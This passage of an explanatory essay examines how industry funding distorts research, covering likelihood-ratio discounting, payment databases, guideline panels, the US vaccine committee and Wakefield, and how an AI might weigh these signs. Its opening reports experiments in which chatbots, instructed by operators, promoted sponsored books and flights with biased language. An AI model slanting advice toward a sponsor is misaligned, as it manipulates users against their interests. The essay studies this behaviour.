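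The operator's instructions also affect how models describe sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that models described sponsored and other books in much the same way unless they were instructed to persuade. When they were, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books and saved most of their caveats for the others. The result resembles spin in journal articles, since outright false claims were rare, though 3 points more common for sponsored books.

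Users comparing prices have an easy defence, which is to ask first for a neutral comparison table. In the Maier experiment, this cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. The table worked because the model already had both prices. It would be much less useful to someone asking about a drug whose maker had left its worst trials unpublished.

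OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both say advertisements should stay separate from a chatbot's ordinary answers and should not influence them. It adds that users can miss a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot discloses it. The researchers wrote the instructions in the flight and book experiments themselves, so the results show what many models would do for an operator with no such rule and are not evidence that either company breaks it.

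### What the experiments have not tested

The experiments differ in how a model could have discovered the interest, and none used an ordinary funding statement as the thing to vary.

| Experiment | What could have alerted the model | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | Stated payments, or a sponsored video segment | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 |
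| Pradhan and Goley | A colleague's passing remark | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Yun and colleagues | Only the wording of the abstract | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Polzak and colleagues | Weaknesses in the studies themselves | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| The drug advertisement study | A label on the advertisement | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| *Ads in AI Chatbots?* | The operator's instructions | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |

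By December 2026 the developers had replaced all the commercial models in the table, so the exact percentages describe systems that most people no longer use, and the 2025 results are the most dated. Newer models may well do better. Three recent Claude models showed no clear effect from advertising, so susceptibility to it is not inevitable. But progress has been uneven. The three Gemini models in the same study were the most easily swayed, and GPT-5.4 gave weight to impossible statistics that it could recognise as impossible when they were presented alone. Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the sponsor most often in the Maier experiment, came out only in February 2026.

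In most of these experiments, models did better when the prompt drew their attention to the problem, such as with a sentence about incentives or a question about spin. A user who already suspects a source can add such a prompt, but someone asking an ordinary question about a sweetener or a weedkiller has no reason to, so a developer would have to build it into the system.

None of the experiments gave a model a whole literature that one sponsor had slanted. Each model saw a single recommendation, advertisement or abstract, or a thread with four participants. MedEvidence used real sets of trials but did not examine who had paid for them. A model might correctly discount a single sponsored trial and still accept the conclusion of 20 trials and three reviews that all depended on the same company's money.

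Researchers could test this with an invented drug, so that the answer couldn't be in any model's training data. They could write a set of trials with a known true effect, have a fictional sponsor fund some of them and withhold the worst results, and then vary only the funding statements. A model should discount the sponsored trials moderately. In Oostrom's study of psychiatric drugs, a drug's advantage was 49% larger when its maker was involved, so a model reading those trials should take about a third off the manufacturer's figure. Ignoring the funding would overstate the drug's effect, and throwing out every sponsored trial would lose much of the evidence.

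A harder version of the test would omit the funding statements, as three-quarters of the reviews of second-hand smoke did. A model would then have to infer a common sponsor from the authors, the choice of comparisons or the missing results. A prompt about motives would help only if it led the model to check for these clues.

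## Which signs of a conflict of interest an AI could weigh

An AI that finds out who paid for a study still has to decide how much less to believe it. That should depend on how often the sponsor's studies report that a product is safe when it is safe, and how often they do so when it is harmful.

### A rule for discounting

Suppose that independent and sponsored studies of a product behave as follows. The figures are invented.

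| Finding | Chance if the product is safe | Chance if it is harmful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent study reports "safe" | 90% | 20% | 4.5 in favour of safety |
| Sponsored study reports "safe" | 99% | 80% | 1.24 in favour of safety |
| Independent study reports "harmful" | 10% | 80% | 8 in favour of harm |
| Sponsored study reports "harmful" | 1% | 20% | 20 in favour of harm |

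A reader who is 50% confident of safety should move to 82% after one independent report of safety, but only to 55% after a sponsored one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten sponsored reports gives about 8.4, less than the 20 from two independent reports.

A report that a product causes harm is stronger evidence when the product's maker funded the study than when the study was independent, because studies funded by the maker hardly ever report harm from a safe product. An AI that threw out all company research would lose this evidence. If a competitor funded the study, a report of harm is weaker evidence than an independent one, so the AI also has to know what the sponsor sells.

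The figure of 8.4 assumes that the ten sponsored studies make their errors separately, which is unlikely if one company designed them all. Suppose that when the product is harmful, there is a 75% chance that the company runs every study with a method that cannot detect the harm. Otherwise its studies detect harm as often as independent ones. A single study of a harmful product then still reports "safe" 80% of the time (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2). But all ten will report "safe" at least 75% of the time, so their combined ratio cannot exceed 0.99 ÷ 0.75, or 1.32, which is hardly more than the ratio for one study.

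This matters most when the evidence conflicts. Suppose ten sponsored studies find a product safe and one independent study finds it harmful. Treating all eleven as independent gives odds of more than 400,000 to one that the product is safe. After the discount for sponsorship, the odds are about even. If the sponsored studies also share a method in the way described, the chance that the product is safe is at most 14%.

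Real figures for such a table are rare because researchers usually don't know the right answer. Second-hand smoke is an exception because we know it is harmful, so the shares that Barnes and Bero counted show how often reviews wrongly called it harmless. Authors with tobacco ties did so in 94% of their reviews, so the ratio for such a review could not have been higher than 1.07. Other authors did so in 13% of theirs, so the ratio could have been as high as 7.5. The funding effect in drug trials is much smaller, so an AI should discount those trials much less.

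The discount should also depend on what the sponsor would lose by being wrong. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested, on more than 1,100 people, the formula that Wu and colleagues later applied to language models. In one scenario, someone recommending a credit card stood to earn a bonus of up to $1,000. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, though the bonus mattered less if the adviser was close to them. When adviser and listener would gain or lose together, a larger incentive made people trust the advice more, as the formula predicts. Similarly, a drug company has more reason to want an accurate answer when it is deciding whether to spend a fortune developing a compound than when it is studying a drug it already sells.

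### Declared funding

The easiest sign to find is a paper's funding statement. *Characteristics of funding of clinical trials* (2017) found such statements in 178 of 200 trials published in leading clinical journals in 2015.

An AI dealing with thousands of papers would probably take funding statements from a database such as Web of Science, and the database would add errors. Earlier checks cited in *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) found that Web of Science missed at least one funder in about 11% of records. In one sample, it lost all the funding information for 7.1% of articles and some of it for 5.8%.

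Matching funders' names to organisations is harder. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) tried to match the 7.4 million versions of funders' names in Web of Science to known organisations. It succeeded for 1.9 million versions, which account for 72% of all mentions. It matched nearly every name that appeared at least 1,000 times, but failed on about 74% of those that appeared no more than about ten times. An AI could therefore trace a large government agency easily but might miss a trade body that had paid for only a few papers. Dalsgaard and colleagues also tried checking the matches with language models, which tended to merge different organisations or to be "confidently incorrect".

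A missing declaration does not show that the authors were independent. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* looked at reviews on six common diagnoses. In 2019, authors declared a personal financial conflict in 50% of Cochrane's reviews but in only 16% of those in other journals. No authors from China declared one. Cochrane has strict rules about conflicts, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that its authors disclose more of the conflicts they have. An AI that marked down every review with a declared conflict and assumed the rest were independent would rate Cochrane's reviews below less transparent ones.

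Language models have been both too lenient and too strict in judging conflicts of interest. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked several models to assess cancer research papers. The models, GPT-5 Nano in particular, often relied on a paper's own statement that there was no conflict. GPT-5 Nano also treated university funding as a possible conflict in some assessments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated laboratories' contracts with the US National Cancer Institute as grounds for suspicion.

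### Payments that authors did not declare

An AI can check some declarations against payment records. *Tip of the Iceberg* explains that US law requires drug and device companies to report payments of more than $10 to physicians and teaching hospitals. The public can search these reports in a database called Open Payments.

El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases*, collected 27 studies that compared authors' declarations with companies' payment records. In the median study, 81% of authors had declarations that did not fully match the records, and 43% had declared none of their recorded ties. Both figures varied widely between studies. They may also be too high, because only three of the 27 studies met all the quality criteria. For example, a study that counts payments unrelated to the paper's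 subject will overcount omissions. The companies' records also have gaps, since some authors declared payments that the companies had not reported.

Many undeclared payments are small. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* checked 247 American doctors and found that 101 had declared no conflict despite receiving more than $100 over three years. The largest group of paid authors, 54 people, had received between $100 and $1,000 without declaring it. In *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology*, by contrast, fewer than 10% of the authors received over 80% of the money. An AI should therefore consider the amount, giving a free dinner less weight than a six-figure consulting contract.

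Open Payments began in 2013 and leaves out most foreign researchers and scientists who are not physicians. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* could include only 43% of the 1,588 authors at a surgical society's 2023 and 2024 meetings, and found that 12% of those had significant ties they had not disclosed. An AI could also miss money if it searched only for fees paid to a doctor. *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* (Su, Hammadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that research payments are the largest category in the database by value, and that companies make some of them through hospitals and other organisations.

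Hidden ties also weaken the evidence from studies that seem independent. *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, on a drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, found 27 reviews whose authors declared no conflict. An online search turned up a financial tie for eight of them (30%). If 30% of apparently independent studies in the worked example behaved like sponsored ones, an apparently independent report of safety would have a ratio of 2.4 instead of 4.5. That probably overstates the problem, because a small speaking fee gives a company much less influence than paying for the whole study.

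*Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* proposes a public registry of researchers' interests in a standard format that software could read. The registry would make ties easier to find but would still miss unreported ones.

### Who controlled the study

A company's money does less damage if the company cannot influence the result. In *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*, Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020) call a study *industry-supported* if a company provides money or materials but independent researchers keep complete control. They call it *industry-controlled* if the company has at least some say in the design and controls the analysis and reporting.

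An AI could check the methods section, the list of contributors and the trial's protocol to see who wrote the protocol, employed the statisticians and drafted the paper. The latest guidance on reporting trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, tells authors to declare their conflicts and describe any steps they took to limit the influence of those conflicts.

This sign is limited because the authors or the sponsor write the description. The acknowledgements in the 2000 glyphosate review, for example, did not reveal the full extent of Monsanto's role. A clear statement that the company ran the analysis is reliable because nobody has a reason to invent it, but a statement that the company had no role is weaker evidence.

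### Papers that share a source

An AI could use public author lists, references and trial registration numbers to group papers that share an author, a funder or a dataset. It could then treat each group as closer to one study than to many. In the worked example, treating the ten sponsored studies as one group lowers their combined ratio from 8.4 to 1.3 or less.

The grouping depends on recognising different names for the same company. *Relationships among commercial practices and author conflicts of interest in biomedical publishing* notes that GlaxoSmithKline can appear as "Glaxo" or "GSK", sometimes in the same disclosure statement. A program that treated each name as a separate company would count three funders instead of one.

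Some overlap is innocent, especially in a small field where most specialists have worked together. Overlap is a reason to count fewer separate judgements, but it does not suggest that anyone behaved badly. An AI would also miss connections that leave no public trace, such as a ghostwriter who worked on several papers.

### Conclusions that split by funding

If an AI can sort the papers on a question by funding, it can compare the conclusions of the industry-funded papers with those of the independent ones, as Barnes and Bero did. When the two groups disagree sharply, it can base its answer mainly on the independent papers.

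Comparing industry-funded papers with independent ones requires a reasonable number of each, and too few of the infant formula trials were independent. There may also be almost no independent papers, as with lead in 1960.

Undeclared ties make the split between industry-tied and independent papers look smaller than it is. If authors with hidden tobacco ties had written 30% of the second-hand smoke reviews in Barnes and Bero's independent group, and had reached the same conclusions as authors with known ties, about 37% of that group would have found no harm instead of 13%. A small split is therefore only weak evidence that funding made little difference.

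### Guideline panels and patient groups

For a guideline, the AI would check the panel members for financial conflicts. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021) combined 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors and found that 45% had a financial conflict. The share ranged from 6% to 100% across studies. In the ten studies with data on undisclosed payments, 32% of authors had received them.

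Undisclosed conflicts are much more common in some specialties than in others. *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses Investigating Interventions* cites studies in which 45% of dermatology guideline authors had undisclosed conflicts, compared with 6% in ear, nose and throat medicine. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) found recorded payments to 81 of 149 American eye-care guideline authors who had declared nothing. An AI should therefore look up the particular panel instead of applying an average.

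An AI should also find out what the conflicted members of a guideline panel did. The two main American heart societies allow up to half of a guideline's authors to have financial conflicts but bar them from voting on the products concerned. A panel that follows this rule deserves more trust than one whose conflicted chair wrote the recommendations. The Publication Plan's *Are conflicts of interest reported transparently in healthcare guidelines?* (2024) describes RIGHT-COI&F, a checklist for judging how fully a guideline reports its funding and conflicts.

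Patient groups are harder to check because the law behind Open Payments covers payments to physicians and teaching hospitals. US Senate staff had to get the figures on payments to pain groups from the manufacturers. Unless a group publishes its donors, an AI may have nothing to look up.

### Retractions and released documents

Retraction notices and company documents are often the strongest evidence of hidden influence, but they come late. An AI answering a question about glyphosate should check whether a review has been retracted and whether later guidelines or reports relied on it. It should not treat the lack of a retraction as an endorsement, since no one requested a retraction until eight years after Monsanto's emails became public.

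The table gives a case that each sign could have caught and the date when an outsider could have used it.

| Sign | Case | When an outsider could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared funding | Kehoe's research on lead | From the 1920s, since Kehoe said openly that industry should pay |
| Payment records | Purdue's speaker fees to J. David Haddox | Too late for the 1997 pain statement, since Open Payments began in 2013 |
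| Sponsor's control | Monsanto's part in the 2000 glyphosate review | Partly in 2000, from the acknowledgements |
| Shared authors or data | Portenoy's involvement in the American and Canadian pain statements | When the Canadian statement appeared |
| Split by funding | Reviews of second-hand smoke | 1998, after Barnes and Bero had identified the ties |
| Panels and patient groups | Opioid makers' payments to 14 pain groups | 2018 |
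| Released documents | The sugar industry's part in the 1967 review | 2016 |

The signs that were useful early appeared in published papers or in what researchers openly said. Signs that depended on a disclosure law, an investigation or a lawsuit emerged years after doctors and officials had acted on the research.

### What journals and reviewers already do

Most journals ask authors to declare their conflicts of interest but do not check what they declare. El-Rayess and colleagues cite a survey in which only 17% of journals had any procedure for checking, and even those often checked only after someone raised a concern. Some fields do not require a declaration. The main association for research on language processing has no compulsory conflict statement, so Bosten and Kleinberg had to use authors' employers as the sign of a conflict. They suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox when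 authors submit a paper.

Cochrane is much stricter about who may write its reviews. The first and last authors and at least two-thirds of the team must have been free of relevant financial conflicts since three years before the review began. Any payment from a company that makes the treatment or a competing one counts as a conflict, even if it was for unrelated work. Current and recent employees of such a company cannot be authors, a rule that would have excluded the Monsanto employee on the 2015 glyphosate review. Authors who worked on a trial may not judge its quality for the review. An AI could apply the same tests to reviews published elsewhere.

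These rules do not stop an independent team from relying on biased trials. Hróbjartsson reports in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* that only 46 of 151 Cochrane reviews stated who had funded the trials they included, and only 16 reported the trial authors' conflicts of interest. Some reviewers overreacted. One team rated all 131 of its trials at high risk of bias because of their funding, which made it impossible to tell better trials from worse ones.

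*Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes how 20 experts helped develop a tool meant to make reviewers more consistent. Reviewers identify the funders and main academic researchers who have conflicts, then decide whether there is "notable concern" about the trial. They also record whether they had enough information to judge. In an earlier version, they assessed the trial's design, conduct, and analysis and reporting separately, so a company that only supplied pills would raise less concern than one that also analysed the data.

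With Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, reviewers can compare the trials that raise concern with the rest, or leave them out and see whether the conclusion changes. TACIT does not give a likelihood ratio, so an AI that used it would still need an estimate of how much funding distorts results in the relevant field. The tool is available to reviewers in an unpublished version, and a paper on it was planned for submission in early 2026. Using it is still optional, since Cochrane calls addressing conflicts in trials "highly desirable", not mandatory.

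Software can already collect much of the information. The simplest programs search for set phrases such as "competing interests", as *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* does. More advanced ones identify the companies and match them to the authors' names or initials. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* draws on 15,374 statements in which such a program had found a conflict, out of 274,246 papers with a conflict statement (about 6%). Many of the other papers probably had no commercial interest to declare, but even a program that reads every statement correctly will repeat any that are false.

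### Three ways to use the signs in an answer

Suppose someone had asked an AI in 1998 whether second-hand smoke was harmful. Of the 106 reviews that Barnes and Bero counted, 39 (37%) concluded that it was not. An AI that only counted reviews might have called the question disputed. An AI that also knew which authors had ties to the tobacco industry could have used that information in three ways.

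In silent reweighting, the AI gives less weight to the reviews by authors with tobacco ties and answers that second-hand smoke is harmful, without mentioning funding. The answer is short and correct, which is all most people asking a quick question would want. But the user cannot see or challenge the weights. If the developer got them wrong, or an operator had changed them to suit an advertiser, nobody outside would know. This approach is most defensible for small, well-measured adjustments, such as reducing a manufacturer's result in an antidepressant trial by about a third.

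The AI could give the share of reviews that found no harm, separately for authors with tobacco ties and for other authors. The user can then check the figures and see why the AI disagrees with a third of the reviews. But users may discount evidence that the AI has already discounted. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* cites research showing that people find science less credible when they learn that it was privately funded. The AI should therefore say when it has already lowered its estimate because of industry funding. It should also mention any other important difference between the groups, such as one having larger or newer trials.

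The AI could **flag low confidence in the consensus** by reporting what experts agree on and warning that their agreement may rest on too few independent sources. Of the three options, only this one would have helped much with lead in 1960, when there were too few independent studies to weight more heavily or compare with the industry's.

Too many warnings would make users distrust sound science. Suppose industry has distorted 100 out of 1,000 expert consensuses, and an AI flags 80 of them but also flags 180 of the 900 sound ones. More than two-thirds of its warnings would then be wrong. They would still be useful, because about 31% of the flagged consensuses would be distorted, compared with 3% of the others. But a warning should lead the user to look more closely, not to assume the consensus is wrong. Anyone who wanted to discredit a sound consensus could also try to trigger a warning by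 pointing to some industry funding.

An AI has to weigh its sources to answer at all, so its practical choice is how much of that weighing to explain. A brief mention of funding is probably enough when the effect is small and the evidence is strong. When there are many industry-funded and many independent studies and the two groups disagree, it is better to show how the results split. When hardly any independent research exists, the AI should say so and name the missing study. In 1960, for example, an AI could have told a health official that doctors considered exhaust from leaded gasoline harmless, that most of their evidence came from a laboratory the manufacturers paid for, and that nobody had properly studied children with low exposure.

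## When the accusation of industry funding is used to create doubt

Someone who wants to discredit a sound scientific consensus can point out that companies paid for some of the research behind it, without having to find a mistake in the evidence. The accusation is often partly true, because companies fund so much medical research that many experienced specialists have worked with one. An AI that looks for signs of a conflict of interest could therefore end up distrusting good advice. The people making the accusation may also have sponsors of their own.

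### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

For more than 60 years the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts, advised the US government on who should get which vaccines. Many federal and state laws refer to its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members.

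Kennedy explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal article that his department, HHS, also posted on its website. He wrote that conflicts of interest had "plagued" the committee and that it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. He also wrote that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee's members until 2028, a reason unrelated to money.

Most of his evidence was old. A congressional investigation in 2000 had found that four of the eight members who voted on the Rotashield vaccine in 1997 had ties to companies developing other rotavirus vaccines. The manufacturer later withdrew Rotashield because it caused bowel obstructions in some infants. The committee should not have allowed those ties, but it is unclear which way they would have influenced the vote. The companies were competing with Rotashield's manufacturer, but a recommendation for one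 rotavirus vaccine might have helped create a market for theirs.

Kennedy has used the figure 97% in two different ways. Before taking office, he said that 97% of the people on the committee had conflicts. In the article, 97% is the share of disclosure forms with something left out, according to a 2009 inspector general's report. An omission can be as minor as a missing date. The inspector general, who looked at all of the CDC's advisory committees, also found a more serious problem. The agency had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the advisers, which gave critics in 2009 good reason to complain.

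*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025), a research letter in *JAMA*, counted the conflicts that members had reported at 99 voting meetings. The average share of voting members with a reported conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, which is less than one person at a typical meeting of 14 voters.

| Years | Any reported conflict | Research funding | Consulting | Shares, royalties or ownership |
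|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 27.8% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 2008–2015 | 13.1% | 12.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2016–2024 | 6.2% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants, which are hard to avoid on a panel that needs people who have run vaccine trials. These figures cover only what members reported, and undeclared payments are common among people who write medical guidelines, so the true share may be higher. But the records also include some past relationships that the CDC would not have counted as conflicts. Lurie used to be a senior official at the FDA, whose vaccine committee the letter also covers. A strict reader could count that against him, but the vaccine committee's disclosures are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

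Only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported a potential conflict, according to Think Global Health. She had conducted vaccine trials and took no part in decisions on vaccines related to her research. The committee's rules also required a member with a conflict to abstain from voting on the same manufacturer's other products and on directly competing vaccines.

Such counts cannot address Kennedy's broader argument that most members probably meant well but worked within a system that enforced a "pro-industry orthodoxy". The idea deserves serious consideration, because something similar happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies funded the scientists whose methods suited them. To support it, Kennedy needed examples of the committee recommending vaccines despite independent evidence against them. Instead, he claimed that it had "never recommended against a vaccine", which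 is wrong. In 2016 the committee advised doctors not to use a nasal-spray flu vaccine, and in 1999 it withdrew its recommendation for Rotashield.

The government had also published the members' disclosures in a way that made conflicts look more common than they were. In March 2025 the CDC launched an online tool for looking up conflicts that members had declared since 2000. According to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, the list includes only members who declared a conflict. Every entry may be accurate, but visitors cannot tell from the list how many members had nothing to declare. This is selective sharing, applied to conflicts of interest instead of experiments. A social media post about the tool had 28.4 million views.

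### Money on the other side

Kennedy promised that the new members would not "directly work for the vaccine industry", but his promise did not cover people who had earned money from lawsuits against it. Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Includes Paid Witnesses Against Merck* (2025) reported that two of his first appointees, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid experts for people suing the vaccine maker Merck. Malone charged $350 an hour, according to the office of Senator Warren, a political opponent of Kennedy's. Kulldorff said in a deposition that his rate was $400 an hour. BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP's Conflicts of Interest Are 'a Red Herring'* reports that Merck won the case over its HPV vaccine and that a court dismissed the one over its mumps vaccine.

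The fees do not show that either man was insincere or wrong about vaccines. The committee's rules treated the two sides alike. According to The Dispatch, members could not hold shares in a vaccine manufacturer or serve as paid witnesses in vaccine lawsuits during their term, but past work as a witness or for a company was allowed.

Kennedy had a similar financial interest. Before taking office, he disclosed $856,559 in fees for referring cases to the law firm Wisner Baum, according to the *Follow Up Letter to RFK on Gardasil Ethics Commitments* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. He was also entitled to 10% of the firm's fees in cases he referred, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. The firm represents people suing Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. Kennedy at first planned to keep his share in cases that did not involve the government. He then told senators that he had not yet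 received any money from the Gardasil lawsuits and would give up his interest in them, according to PolitiFact. Merck has since settled Gardasil claims, and members of Congress have renewed their questions about his former stake.

Joe Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told BioSpace that many of the new members had "intellectual conflicts of interest", meaning settled views about vaccines. Kennedy had made much the same charge against the old members when he complained about orthodoxy. Settled views are a poor test for either group, because anyone who has studied a subject for years will have formed opinions about it. But a person's conclusions are less informative when they match a strong opinion the person already held, and more informative when they go against it.

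### What happened to the advice

In September 2025 the new committee stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for everyone and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it did the same for hepatitis B vaccination of infants, including newborns. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, mostly without consulting the committee.

The new committee's recommendations can be right even if the reason for replacing the old committee was bad, and some of the changes were less extreme than the controversy suggested. In October 2025, *So far, ACIP vaccine recommendations in line with the world* (Serebrov, 2025) found that the committee's advice still matched what other countries did or was more generous. The hepatitis B vote came later, but Britain also gives that vaccine at birth only to babies at higher risk.

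On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended the committee's votes and the new childhood schedule. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and picked "distinctly unqualified" people. The government appealed only the ruling on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained his legal grounds for blocking the appointees, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*.

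By then the committee had not met since the ruling. President Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Medical societies had published their own childhood schedules, which some states adopted. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) describes the societies as trying to fill the committee's role.

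An AI that treated the committee's position as the expert consensus would have changed its answer on hepatitis B in December 2025 and changed it back in March 2026. The judge's ruling concerned how Kennedy chose the members and adopted the changes, so it provided no evidence about the vaccine. An AI could realistically make this mistake, because the language models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked government agencies above every other source. It would do better to take the change in membership into account and examine the evidence each panel had used.

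### Andrew Wakefield and the lawyers

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents or doctors of eight of the children linked the start of the problems to the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The authors wrote that they "did not prove an association", but Wakefield called publicly for doctors to stop using the combined vaccine. Vaccination rates in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% by 2003–04.

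Readers of the paper did not know that Richard Barr, a solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the makers of MMR, had hired Wakefield two years earlier. The journalist Brian Deer revealed the connection in 2004 and later established that Wakefield had received £435,643 in fees, plus expenses. The money came from the Legal Aid Board, a public body that paid for people's lawsuits. Even if Wakefield had declared this funding, a program that searched the funding statement for company names would have missed it.

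The link to the lawsuit also affected which children the hospital saw, because some families reached Wakefield through campaigners and lawyers. Suppose 500,000 toddlers get a vaccine each year, one in 200 is autistic, and parents first notice the signs at some random point during the year. About 96 families would notice them in the two weeks after the injection by coincidence alone. A lawyer looking for clients could find 12 such families whether or not the vaccine caused autism, so the likelihood ratio of their stories is close to 1.

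Britain's medical regulator found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty in 2010 and struck him off the medical register, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. Wakefield denies wrongdoing. The better reason to reject his claim is that larger studies did not support it. In 2002 Danish researchers compared about 441,000 vaccinated children with 97,000 unvaccinated children and found autism no more common among the vaccinated. Their funders included the CDC and an American charity founded by parents of autistic children, who had no reason to protect a vaccine maker.

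The problem of paid experts extends beyond Wakefield. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose witnesses much as companies choose scientists, and an expert with an unhelpful opinion seldom testifies. In court, the other side can ask about an expert's fee, but journal readers depend on the author to declare it. It therefore matters that Jason MacLean, one of the critics of the glyphosate papers, had been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup.

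### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. In 1993 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman raised a similar objection to medical journals' growing concern with conflicts of interest. He called this concern "the new McCarthyism in science" and argued that readers should judge a piece of work on its merits.

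Rothman's objection works well for arguments that a reader can check. R. A. Fisher's consulting for the tobacco industry does not affect whether his genetic argument was right. Cornfield answered it with arithmetic that would have been just as good if a tobacco company had paid for it.

Testimony differs from argument because the listener relies on the speaker for something she cannot check herself. In a 2001 paper on how novices can choose between experts, Alvin Goldman lists the experts' interests and biases among the things a novice may properly consider. Most scientific papers are part argument and part testimony. A reader can check the calculations, but she has to trust that the authors did not run three other trials and leave them out. The sponsor's interest is relevant to the part she has to take on trust.

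A source's stake can justify rejecting a claim only when little else supports it. Suppose a reader gives a surprising claim a 5% chance of being true. She then reads a supporting report that she believes is independent. With a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the report raises her estimate to 19%. If she learns that it came from someone with a stake, and that its ratio is really 1.24, she should go back to about 6%, which for practical purposes means rejecting the claim.

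### When dissent does harm

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent damages science itself, because researchers waste time answering it and become afraid to work on the subject. They wrote mainly about climate change. They gave four conditions that are together enough to make dissent from a hypothesis harmful:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
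- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It guards too much against *producer risk* (restricting something harmless) and too little against *public risk* (allowing something harmful).
- The two risks fall largely on different people.

Tobacco research in the 1970s meets all four conditions, but Wakefield's paper fails the third because he claimed to be protecting the public from a manufacturer. Biddle and Leuschner did not say that dissent does harm only under these conditions. But an AI that used them as its only test would look much harder at a company's scientists than at the experts who testify against the company.

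In their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann say they think no such test is reliable enough to use. Outsiders can rarely establish a dissenter's motives, and someone acting in bad faith can still raise a correct objection. Scientists disagree about their standards, and people can reasonably disagree about how to trade one risk against another. They also warn that campaigns against bad dissent make honest critics afraid to speak. They would put more effort into making scientific institutions trustworthy and openly debating the values behind a policy.

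The history of lead supports their argument. Robert Kehoe, the leading expert of his day, dismissed Clair Patterson, and Herbert Needleman faced misconduct charges, so a test that relied on such judgements would have counted against two men who were right. The argument is weaker for tobacco, where the companies kept repeating objections for decades after scientists had answered them. An AI can check whether an objection has a good answer, and whether the critic has responded to that answer, without judging the critic's motives. It will sometimes get this wrong too, but it will be reasoning from evidence that others can examine.

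### A company trial that held up

In December 2020, a rule of rejecting company research would have meant dismissing good evidence that a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Pfizer and BioNTech had tested the vaccine in a trial of about 43,500 people. Pfizer was responsible for the design, analysis and writing, which makes the trial industry-controlled by Cochrane's definition. The company reported 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%.

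Public health bodies soon had their own data. Clalit, the largest health provider in Israel, matched nearly 600,000 vaccinated people with as many unvaccinated people and found that two doses prevented 94% of symptomatic cases. Public Health England, a government agency, found 89% protection among people aged 80 and over. Neither study assigned people to vaccination at random, but the two used different data and methods, and both came close to the company's figure.

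The independent work also found things the trial could not have shown. A side effect that affects one person in 50,000 would probably not appear among the roughly 22,000 people who received the vaccine in the trial. Doctors and health agencies later identified a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, and found that protection against infection faded within months. A reader could therefore trust the main result in 2021 and still want somebody other than Pfizer to look for rare harms.

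### How an AI should treat such accusations

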